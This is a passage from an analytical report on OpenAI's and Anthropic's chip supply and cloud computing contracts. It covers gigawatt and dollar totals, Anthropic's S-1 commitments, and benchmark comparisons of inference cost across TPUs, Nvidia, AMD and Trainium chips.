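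The later years are much less certain. In September, Broadcom forecast about 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 and could foresee more than 5 gigawatts after that, according to SiliconANGLE. To complete the original 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, OpenAI would have to install about 8.7 gigawatts in two years. Up to 3.7 gigawatts of the original total are therefore not yet covered by Broadcom's forecast.

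### Amazon and Google

OpenAI has two contracts with Amazon, and only the second involves Amazon's own chips. In February 2026, OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of a $100 billion expansion of its existing cloud contract, according to OpenAI (2026). The agreement covers Trainium3 and Trainium4, although Amazon did not expect to start delivering Trainium4 until 2027.

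OpenAI will also use some of this capacity to run products that Amazon sells to its own customers, including Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Amazon supplies OpenAI, sells its products and is one of its investors.

The Google plan is the least certain item in the table. In late October 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy Google's TPUs, according to the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The financial terms are unknown. OpenAI had also advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its most advanced models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference.

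OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google's cloud in 2025, then said it had no current plans to use them. The job advertisement suggests a more serious effort this time, because few companies would adapt their training software for a brief trial. Still, nobody can add the plan to a total until one of the companies discloses its size.

### Why cloud contracts are hard to assign to a chip maker

OpenAI's largest contracts by value are with cloud companies, and most do not specify a chip designer. The two biggest are with Oracle and Microsoft, which both buy chips from several designers.

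OpenAI's contract with Oracle could cover at least three kinds of chip. Besides the Nvidia GPUs at Abilene, Oracle buys AMD's Helios racks and will offer Google's TPUs from 2027. Oracle has not named the customers for those TPUs. OpenAI is an obvious candidate, since it is one of Oracle's largest customers and wants TPUs, but there is no direct evidence that it will get them through Oracle.

Microsoft's contract is even harder to assign to a single chip supplier. Microsoft already runs Nvidia GPUs for OpenAI, has ordered Helios racks and designs its own AI chips. If it also buys 40% of the Jalapeño chips and rents them to OpenAI, about half a gigawatt of the capacity that Broadcom expects in 2027 would fall under both the Microsoft contract and the Broadcom deal.

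The exception is OpenAI's first contract with Amazon, which OpenAI (2025) described as a $38 billion commitment for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, all due to be in place by the end of 2026. Nvidia very likely included these GPUs in its 12 gigawatts.

| Cloud contract | Value | Chips it may pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Nvidia GPUs; possibly AMD GPUs and, from 2027, Google TPUs |
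| Microsoft | $250 billion | Nvidia GPUs; possibly AMD GPUs, Jalapeño and Microsoft's own chips |
| Amazon, February 2026 | $100 billion | About 2 GW of Trainium; possibly other chips and services |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $38 billion | Nvidia GPUs |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs |

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to add up the chip deals in gigawatts and treat the cloud contracts as a way of paying for them. If Nvidia is counted once, at 12 gigawatts, instead of through its three separate announcements, OpenAI's total is 30.75 gigawatts: 12 from Nvidia, 10 from Broadcom, 6 from AMD, 2 from Amazon and 0.75 from Cerebras. Nvidia's share would then be 39%. This matches J.P. Morgan's figure only by coincidence, because Broadcom's share would be 33%, compared with 24% in J.P. Morgan's report. Including the optional capacity in Ohio would raise Nvidia's share to about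 46%.

OpenAI's plans support this method. It told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), an earlier issue of the same newsletter. The chip deals already cover that amount. If the Oracle and Microsoft contracts were additional, they would add roughly 8 gigawatts at Oracle's price. OpenAI may have raised its target since April, especially after the Ohio deal, but the close match between the chip deals and the April target suggests that most of the cloud capacity is already counted in those deals.

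OpenAI's five cloud contracts total about $710 billion, and it forecasts spending about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Some of the $710 billion is due after 2030 because the Amazon contracts run well beyond that year, but the forecast is still too small to also cover $600 billion of Nvidia equipment. Cloud companies and other owners will pay Nvidia for much of that equipment and recover the cost by renting it to OpenAI over many years.

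### Why OpenAI uses several suppliers

OpenAI's most consistent explanation for using several suppliers is that it needs more computing power than any one of them can provide. In August its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said "We're going to need a lot of compute" and named Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as sources. In OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of the Broadcom deal, chief executive Sam Altman likewise presented the company's own chips as an addition to what its partners were building.

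OpenAI also gives cost as a reason. Its president, Greg Brockman, argued that designing more of its own equipment would let the company run its models more efficiently and make AI cheaper and more reliable for users. OpenAI expects the Trainium agreement to lower its costs too.

Journalists often say that OpenAI also wants to depend less on Nvidia. OpenAI is more guarded about this in public, and its June announcement of Jalapeño does not mention Nvidia. Parekh notes, however, that OpenAI reached a new deal with Nvidia soon after it began renting TPUs in 2025. That timing is what one would expect if having alternatives gave OpenAI bargaining power, though it doesn't prove that one event caused the other.

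OpenAI has also had more freedom to choose suppliers since it revised its partnership with Microsoft in October 2025. It signed its first Amazon contract less than a week later, as Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) reported.

OpenAI's need for capacity explains its orders better than a wish to leave Nvidia does. Its planned Nvidia capacity grew from at least 10 gigawatts to about 12 in the same year that it signed most of its other suppliers. Nvidia's share of OpenAI's orders is falling because the total has grown so quickly, and OpenAI has not replaced many of Nvidia's chips.

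### Which deals could shrink

The AMD agreement and the two Amazon contracts are the firmest, because OpenAI has described them as definitive or as commitments. Even these could change. The published terms of the AMD deal include no penalty for buying less than 6 gigawatts, though the warrants reward OpenAI for completing the order.

Nvidia's 12 gigawatts include GPUs that are already running and "planned" commitments that the two companies could still revise. The Ohio lease is firmer than the original letter of intent, but it takes effect in stages as the data centers open. Broadcom's deal is fairly secure through 2027 but much less secure after that. The Google plan might still not happen.

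Analysts disagree more about who bears the risk in these contracts than about whether the risk exists. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein saw limited near-term risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He was more concerned about companies that mainly rent out computing power, which rely on expensive financing and could suffer if the capacity shortage eased.

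A supplier's risk therefore depends largely on whether it could find another customer. Nvidia argues that it could rent the Ohio site to someone else if OpenAI left, because so many companies use its GPUs. Owners of Jalapeño chips would find it harder to replace OpenAI, because few outside the company have experience with the chip, even though OpenAI designed it to run other companies' models too. Microsoft may therefore take a larger risk on a rack of Jalapeño chips than on a rack of Nvidia's.

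Some suppliers do not expect most of the revenue from their deals for years. SB Energy reported a backlog of about $439 billion in future business but expected to record only about $1 billion of it as revenue within 24 months. It called the total a "hypothetical estimate", according to the financial newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Oracle's backlog was $664 billion across all its customers, almost ten times its annual revenue. The newsletter cautions that a ratio this large is normal for a company that is still building and does not predict whether customers will pay.

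Investors are sensitive to OpenAI's ability to pay. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. The gap came from a difference in accounting rather than a fall in sales, but CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%.

OpenAI risks having to pay for capacity before its revenue has caught up. Spread evenly over five years, $750 billion would be $150 billion a year, three times its annualised revenue in September. Its suppliers can also pull back. Nvidia dropped its planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, then in August halved a promised $250 billion of support, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

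## Anthropic's deals, supplier by supplier

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine than OpenAI's because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before such a sale, a company in the United States must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. It filed the third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 17 November and priced its shares at $83 each the next day.

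Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, in the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists the main deals. The terms of the largest come from two accounts of the filings, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

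| Supplier and date | Chips | Gigawatts | Dollars | Term | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026, amended through October | Mainly TPUs | About 1 in 2026 | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom, spring 2026 | TPUs | About 3.5 | Notes cover up to $42 billion of rent | Capacity starts in 2027 | Access depends on Anthropic's commercial success |
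| Google and other providers | More TPUs | – | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Trainium | Up to 5 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach, or any part not delivered |
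| SpaceX, May 2026, later expanded | Nvidia GPUs | At least 0.3 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| AMD, July 2026 | AMD GPUs | Up to 2 | – | Deliveries start in the first half of 2027 | – |
| Akamai | – | – | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | – |
| CoreWeave | Probably Nvidia GPUs | – | $6.8 billion | Several years | – |
| Nscale | Probably Nvidia GPUs | – | Yearly value about 23 times Nscale's revenue | – | – |
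| TeraWulf, July 2026 | None; a data center lease | 0.4 | – | 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028 | – |

Most of the gigawatt figures come from company announcements. Anthropic published many of its contracts with the S-1 but blacked out large parts of them, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The missing details include the price of each pod, a cluster of linked chips.

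Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts are on top of the 1 gigawatt that Google was already bringing online in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Together they make up most of Anthropic's 5-gigawatt TPU order, so the order probably includes Google's October 2025 deal. If so, Cembalest may have reached a higher figure for TPUs by also counting some of the capacity due from 2028.

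### The minimum-spend contracts

Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of computing under its $110 billion contract with Amazon, it would owe the other $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

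Sean calculates that the minimums, spread evenly over each contract, come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The total of roughly $34 billion is slightly less than Anthropic already spends on computing and infrastructure, which cost it $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. If its needs keep growing, Anthropic should have little trouble using what it must pay for. The minimums would matter more if it wanted to move a large part of its work to another supplier.

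Anthropic can end each of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the problem. Needing less capacity or finding a cheaper chip is not grounds for ending them.

The contracts differ most on late delivery. Microsoft will provide its capacity in instalments, and Anthropic can cancel any undelivered instalment and keep the rest. Anthropic may have reason to do so. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, although that capacity isn't necessarily meant for Anthropic.

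Anthropic has no similar right to cancel part of its contract with Google or Amazon. It could leave over a delay only if the delay were a serious breach that the supplier failed to fix. Google and Amazon don't earn revenue on the capacity until they deliver it, so they lose revenue while they are late. But Anthropic could run short of computing capacity and have to rent more at short notice.

Anthropic spent about $5 billion renting short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

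Suppliers can rely on the minimums only if Anthropic can pay them, and in the short run it looks able to. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale it closed on 20 November raised about another $92 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its commitments for the 12 months after September come to $70.7 billion.

Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments in later years depends on revenue growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

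### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the difference comes from new contracts, and some from what each total includes.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September | At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| 26 October | Up to $567 billion | Computing contracts in the first public S-1 |
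| 28 October | Roughly $800 billion | A wider reading of the same S-1 |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |
| 14 November | $671.5 billion | Signed computing contracts, without data center leases |

The September figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same amount. Anthropic was still signing contracts at the time. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) traced $245 billion of deals that Anthropic signed or amended after June.

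Anthropic's first S-1 left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves, and they chose different ones. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lower of the two October figures. About $540 billion of that total comes from the four largest cloud contracts and the high end of the estimate for extra TPUs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected Anthropic to need more.

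Leases explain most of the jump in November. Half of the $900.9 billion, an estimated $451.2 billion, is future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September. The total also includes other commitments made after that date. AIStockWire's lower figure leaves out data center leases, because a tenant often resells the space as cloud computing and the same money could be counted twice. However, it counts contracts at their maximum value, so it isn't conservative.

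The 10 November figure of $900.9 billion excludes some estimated computing payments. The 2 November filing listed another $150 billion to $175 billion of these separately from its main total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The extra TPU capacity probably accounts for all but $25 billion of this. Adding these payments to the $900.9 billion gives $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

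Much less of the money is firmly committed. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For example, some leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including the three with minimum spends. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

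### TPUs in dollars and in gigawatts

Reports have tied roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to TPUs, which would be 44% of the $900.9 billion total. But if the $400 billion includes the extra TPU capacity from 2028, that capacity must be added to the total too, and the share falls to 37% or 38%.

The contracts with known values are Google's minimum, the $42 billion of Broadcom rent and the extra capacity. Together they come to between $288 billion and $313 billion of the $400 billion, and some of Google's minimum may pay for other cloud services. The remaining $87 billion to $112 billion would have to come from further TPU rent or from leases on the buildings that house the TPUs. That is plausible, since Anthropic has many leases that have not started, but no one can check it without the prices that Anthropic blacked out.

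J.P. Morgan's figures of 16% for TPUs and 6% for Trainium include OpenAI's deals as well as Anthropic's. The next table compares gigawatts and dollars for Anthropic alone. The gigawatts come from State of AI Report's tracker. The first dollar column covers only contracts with cloud companies, and the second adds the Broadcom rent and the midpoint of the estimate for extra TPUs. AMD is left out because its deal has no public dollar value.

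| Chips | Gigawatts | Cloud contracts | Cloud contracts plus other TPU deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | 5 (44%) | $121 billion (30%) | $301 billion (52%) |
| Amazon Trainium | 5 (44%) | $110 billion (27%) | $110 billion (19%) |
| Nvidia GPUs | 1.3 (12%) | $172 billion (43%) | $172 billion (30%) |

Nvidia is a distant third in gigawatts, but in dollars it ranks first among the cloud contracts and second once the other TPU deals are included. The $172 billion combines Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Nvidia will receive only part of that, because the cloud companies also pay for buildings and electricity and make a profit.

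One reason for the difference is that the tracker counts only 0.3 gigawatts at SpaceX, from the Colossus 1 site. According to the SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's agreements also cover Colossus 2. The 550,000 Nvidia GPUs there would draw about 1.1 gigawatts if they use as much power as the GB200. If Anthropic rented all of them, Nvidia's share of the gigawatts would rise to about 20%, still less than half its share of the cloud contracts in dollars.

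Price accounts for more of the gap. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity arrives in December. Unless SpaceX has added many more GPUs by then, Anthropic would pay about $26 billion a year per gigawatt even if it rented every GPU at both sites. The TPU contract discussed in the 2025 forum post worked out at about $10 billion.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon has a minimum of $110 billion over ten years. Spread across all 5 gigawatts, that is only $2.2 billion a year per gigawatt, which is probably too low to be the full price, even though Trainium is cheap. More likely, the capacity will arrive gradually and the minimum covers only part of it. If Anthropic takes all 5 gigawatts, it will probably pay Amazon far more than the minimum.

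The SpaceX figure, by contrast, is a maximum. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the contracts allowed, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 until it left in mid-2027. Nvidia's share of the cloud contracts would then fall from 43% to about 24%. Dollar totals therefore depend heavily on whether they use minimums or maximums, while gigawatt totals don't reflect differences in price and contract length.

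### How Anthropic uses three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. It does not reserve one kind of chip for each task, unlike OpenAI, whose Jalapeño chip is for inference only. The Amazon deal covers both training and inference, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) announced its TPU deal with Google and Broadcom in April, it said it planned to use the new chips for its most advanced models and to meet customer demand.

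Amazon remains Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, so Anthropic probably does much of its training on Trainium. Training and research take up most of its computing budget. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Anthropic says it uses three kinds of chip mainly to match each job to the hardware that suits it best and to make its service less exposed to problems with any one platform. Having software ready for all three also strengthens its bargaining position with each supplier. But Anthropic has to do extra engineering to keep its models working properly on every kind of chip.

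Anthropic is adding Nvidia capacity mainly where it can get it quickly. Demand for its Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information. Most of the new TPUs would not arrive until 2027, but SpaceX already had working GPUs. The two companies signed their first agreements in May, and SpaceX began providing capacity the same month. The planned price of $3.1 billion a month is about two and a half times the original $1.25 billion.

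At the original rate, SpaceX would have received $3.75 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic classifies these contracts as short-term, they could account for most of the $5 billion that pushed the company into an operating loss.

Anthropic's other Nvidia contracts run longer. It committed to spending $30 billion on Azure when it announced its deal with Microsoft in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The minimum in the filing is 50% higher. Anthropic also has a $6.8 billion agreement with CoreWeave. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that this agreement appears in a CoreWeave press release but not in CoreWeave's SEC filings. Nscale is another likely source of Nvidia GPUs, though it still has to finance much of what it plans to build.

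Anthropic will add AMD chips in 2027, its fourth kind alongside Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. By then it will probably be using much more Nvidia hardware than it did before it signed most of its TPU and Trainium deals.

### Dependence on Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon designed the chips for 10 of the 13.3 gigawatts that the State of AI Report attributes to Anthropic. They also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it, most directly through Google's Gemini. Anthropic already used both companies' chips before the recent deals, so the deals have increased its dependence on them more than they have replaced a dependence on Nvidia.

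The minimum-spend contracts tie Anthropic to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, so it can't easily leave if either delivers late. In a TPU shortage, Google might be tempted to keep the chips for Gemini. Anthropic would then lose capacity to a competitor and might struggle to prove a serious breach.

Anthropic also matters less as a customer to Google and Amazon than to its smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract equals about 4% of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 1.5% for Amazon, but 39% for Akamai and 63% for SpaceX. A threat by Anthropic to leave would therefore worry SpaceX much more than Amazon.

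Amazon's investment gives it a different reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If Amazon damaged Anthropic by withholding chips, it could lose more as an investor than it gained as a competitor. Google also owns Anthropic shares, including about $10 billion of shares it bought under an agreement in March.

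Neither Amazon nor Google can use its shares to control Anthropic. The shares carry almost no voting rights, and contracts limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each company can waive its own limit. They have more influence through their financing. Amazon, for example, will provide up to $15 billion more in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep expanding with Amazon.

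Nvidia GPUs are the obvious fallback, because many cloud companies rent them out. But Anthropic's largest contract for them is with SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary makes the competing Grok models. From early 2027, SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are much harder to get out of, but they better protect it from suddenly losing capacity.

Anthropic is still better placed with two large suppliers than it would be if it depended on a single company for both chips and data centers. Google and Amazon compete with each other, and once Anthropic has met its minimums, it can give new orders to whichever offers better terms.

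Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini, and the 20-year lease with TeraWulf in Kentucky will give it about 401 megawatts. With chips leased through Broadcom, Anthropic could run TPUs without renting them from Google's cloud, though it would still depend on Google to design the next generation.

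## How rival chips compare with Nvidia's on speed, cost and software

OpenAI and Anthropic care more about the cost of producing an answer and the engineering needed to run their models on an unfamiliar chip than about gigawatts or contract values. Those figures do not measure how much work a chip does. In tests from autumn 2026, Google's TPU matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on several models. AMD's older GPUs usually cost more per answer than Nvidia's. The main public benchmark had no results yet for Amazon's Trainium. AI agents have made it cheaper to move software to a new chip, but checking that the moved software works is still slow.

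### What decides the cost of inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual measure of inference cost is the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the system ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour

The hourly cost of a chip starts with its price, spread over its working life. Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for Google's Ironwood TPU comes to 27 cents an hour over five years, compared with 75 to 96 cents for Nvidia's GB200. If the chips lasted four years, these figures would rise by a quarter. The owner also pays for servers, networking, buildings and financing. With these costs included, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts an hour at $1.03 for Ironwood and $1.86 for a GB200 on its test results page, *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. Both figures assume a very large owner.

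Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. A GB200 with its share of the rack draws about 2.1 kilowatts, which would cost 17 cents an hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a lab that is already using all the power available to it can't add more chips, so it may prefer the chip that produces the most tokens per watt, even if each token costs more.

The number of tokens a chip can produce per second depends heavily on its memory. For each token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 22 terabytes a second, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Reading the whole memory once therefore takes about 13 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and needed all of it for every token, each user would get at most 76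 tokens a second. Speculative decoding is one way around this limit: a small model guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass.

One pass through memory can serve many users, so chip owners group requests. A larger group lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer. The chip must also store data, known as the KV cache, for every conversation in progress, so a chip with more memory can hold more conversations.

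Large models run on several chips at once, which have to exchange results at every layer of the model. Nvidia links 72 GPUs through switches in a single rack, while each Ironwood TPU connects directly to six neighbours in a network of up to 9,216 chips. Small delays in these exchanges add up across layers. Google's engineers saved about 80 microseconds per layer by combining two messages between TPUs into one, which came to 4.6 milliseconds per pass through a DeepSeek model with 58 layers that need the message.

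Utilisation also affects the cost per token, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. A system with work for only half the day costs nearly twice as much per token as one that is always busy. Benchmarks run chips under a steady load, so a lab's real costs will be higher.

### A worked example

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how quickly and cheaply different chips run the same models. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the benchmark's first TPU results in September, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, Blackwell GPUs for ordinary servers rather than full racks. The chips ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

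| | Ironwood TPU | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost per chip | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Millions of tokens per hour | 33.7 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 20 per second per user | 3.6 cents | 5.4 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per second per user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |

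The TPU figure in the fourth row is $1.21 divided by 33.7. The $1.21 is the cost to an outside buyer, calculated from the 50% advantage over the B200 that Ibarra and colleagues reported, whereas the Nvidia costs assume that a large cloud company owns the chips. At Google's own cost of $1.03 an hour, the TPU figure would be 3.1 cents.

At the slower speed, the three chips process almost the same number of tokens, so most of the TPU's advantage comes from its price. At 100 tokens a second per user, each Nvidia chip processes roughly a fifth more tokens than the TPU, but the TPU still costs less per token. All three chips cost four to five times as much per token at this faster speed.

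These figures are the hourly cost divided by input and output tokens combined. Dividing by output tokens alone would make them about nine times as high, or 32 cents for the TPU at the slower speed.

In Ironwood's cheapest result, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. For complete answers that took around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood.

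### Google's TPU against the GB300

The TPU compares less well with the GB300, partly because the GB300 comes in a rack of 72 linked GPUs. The GB300 also benefits from disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips processes prompts and another generates answers. Google had long used this method for Gemini, but in September its software for outside customers did not fully support it. Over the middle range of response times, the GB300's performance per dollar was about 30% better, even when the TPU was priced at Google's own cost. For an outside buyer, the gap would have been closer to 50%.

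By 5 November, Google and its partners had added disaggregated serving for at least one model. That day, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported new results from AgentX, a part of InferenceX that replays long sessions with AI agents. These sessions are closer to how people use coding agents than the single requests in the September test.

| Model | TPU's number format | Result for the TPU |
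|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 8-bit | Better per dollar than the GB300 in 8-bit at every speed; level with it in 4-bit |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8-bit, at 60 to 300 tokens a second per user; behind Nvidia in 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 4-bit model | Competitive with the GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times the tokens per dollar of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
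| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 4-bit model | Competitive per dollar, although Meta designed the model for GPUs |

The number format can change the result. A model takes up half as much memory in 4-bit form as in 8-bit form, and recent Nvidia GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers directly, while Ironwood can't. Rounding numbers that far can make answers worse, so whether Nvidia's 4-bit result is the right comparison depends on how much quality a lab will give up. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that the B300 offers 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100, but cautions that both the chip and the number format changed.

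Nvidia responded by having engineers and AI agents work on its software through nights and weekends. Shan and colleagues report that in the first new 4-bit result for the GB300, its performance per dollar was still 1.64 times worse than the TPU's in 8-bit over most of the range. But in their summary of the same model they rate the two as roughly level, so the size of the TPU's lead is unclear. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using 4-bit, but doubt it can do so on every model when both chips use 8-bit.

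Cembalest's report also compares the TPU with the GB300. The comparison may be based on the November results, since SemiAnalysis published them about ten days before the report, but this is unconfirmed.

SemiAnalysis doesn't make chips, so its tests are more independent than a supplier's. But suppliers help prepare the results. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours on TPU software and tuned some of it for InferenceX. Inferact and RadixArk, which submitted the Kimi and Muse results, both work with Google. The benchmark therefore shows the performance an expert team can get from a chip. That is a reasonable guide for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such teams, though they run their own models and pay prices SemiAnalysis can only estimate.

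An older test divided each chip's rental price by the number of tokens it produced, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second. The cost per million tokens was $1.06 for Nvidia's H100, $2.24 for AMD's MI300X and $5.13 for Google's TPU v6e, Aigazine reported from data by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That TPU is a generation older than Ironwood, and its rental price includes Google's profit. A small customer paying list prices could lose money by switching to TPUs, while a lab with a large negotiated contract could save money.

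### AMD and Amazon

AMD's best recent result is on the Kimi K3 model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar when complete responses took between 40 and 60 seconds. The AMD system used the company's own serving software, ATOM, while the Nvidia system used vLLM, a widely used open-source alternative. SemiAnalysis urged AMD to add its improvements to vLLM so that more customers could use them.

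AMD did much worse on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 50 tokens a second per user in agent sessions, the MI355X cost 138% more per token than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. The GB300 cost 54% more than the B200, but still much less than the MI355X. In a separate set of SemiAnalysis results for the model, *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the MI355X cost about eight to nine times as much as the GB300.

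Missing software can cause gaps like these. Agent sessions build up a lot of KV cache, and a server can move some of it from the GPU to CPU memory. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that this transfer was slow on AMD's chips with vLLM because AMD's software had no function for copying many pieces of data together until version 7.14. A buyer comparing specifications would not have noticed the problem.

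The chips OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered from AMD are newer. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than Nvidia's Rubin, and its memory speed and peak 8-bit computing speed are slightly higher. Its weakness is the network inside the Helios rack, where up to 85% of the links need extra chips to strengthen the signal. Each rack needs more than 550 of these chips, which add cost, use power and slow assembly.

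AMD says its own benchmarks show Helios producing up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Rubin rack, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). OpenAI had been running models on Helios for three months by late July, which is better evidence that the system works. OpenAI has not said how much those models cost to run on Helios compared with Nvidia's hardware.

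SemiAnalysis planned to add Trainium2 and Trainium3 to InferenceX but had not done so by early November. Trainium2's low estimated cost per gigawatt is a poor guide to its cost per token. The best public evidence for Trainium is that Anthropic has kept ordering it after using it on a large scale, although Amazon's investment in Anthropic may have influenced that decision.

### Why there is no single ranking

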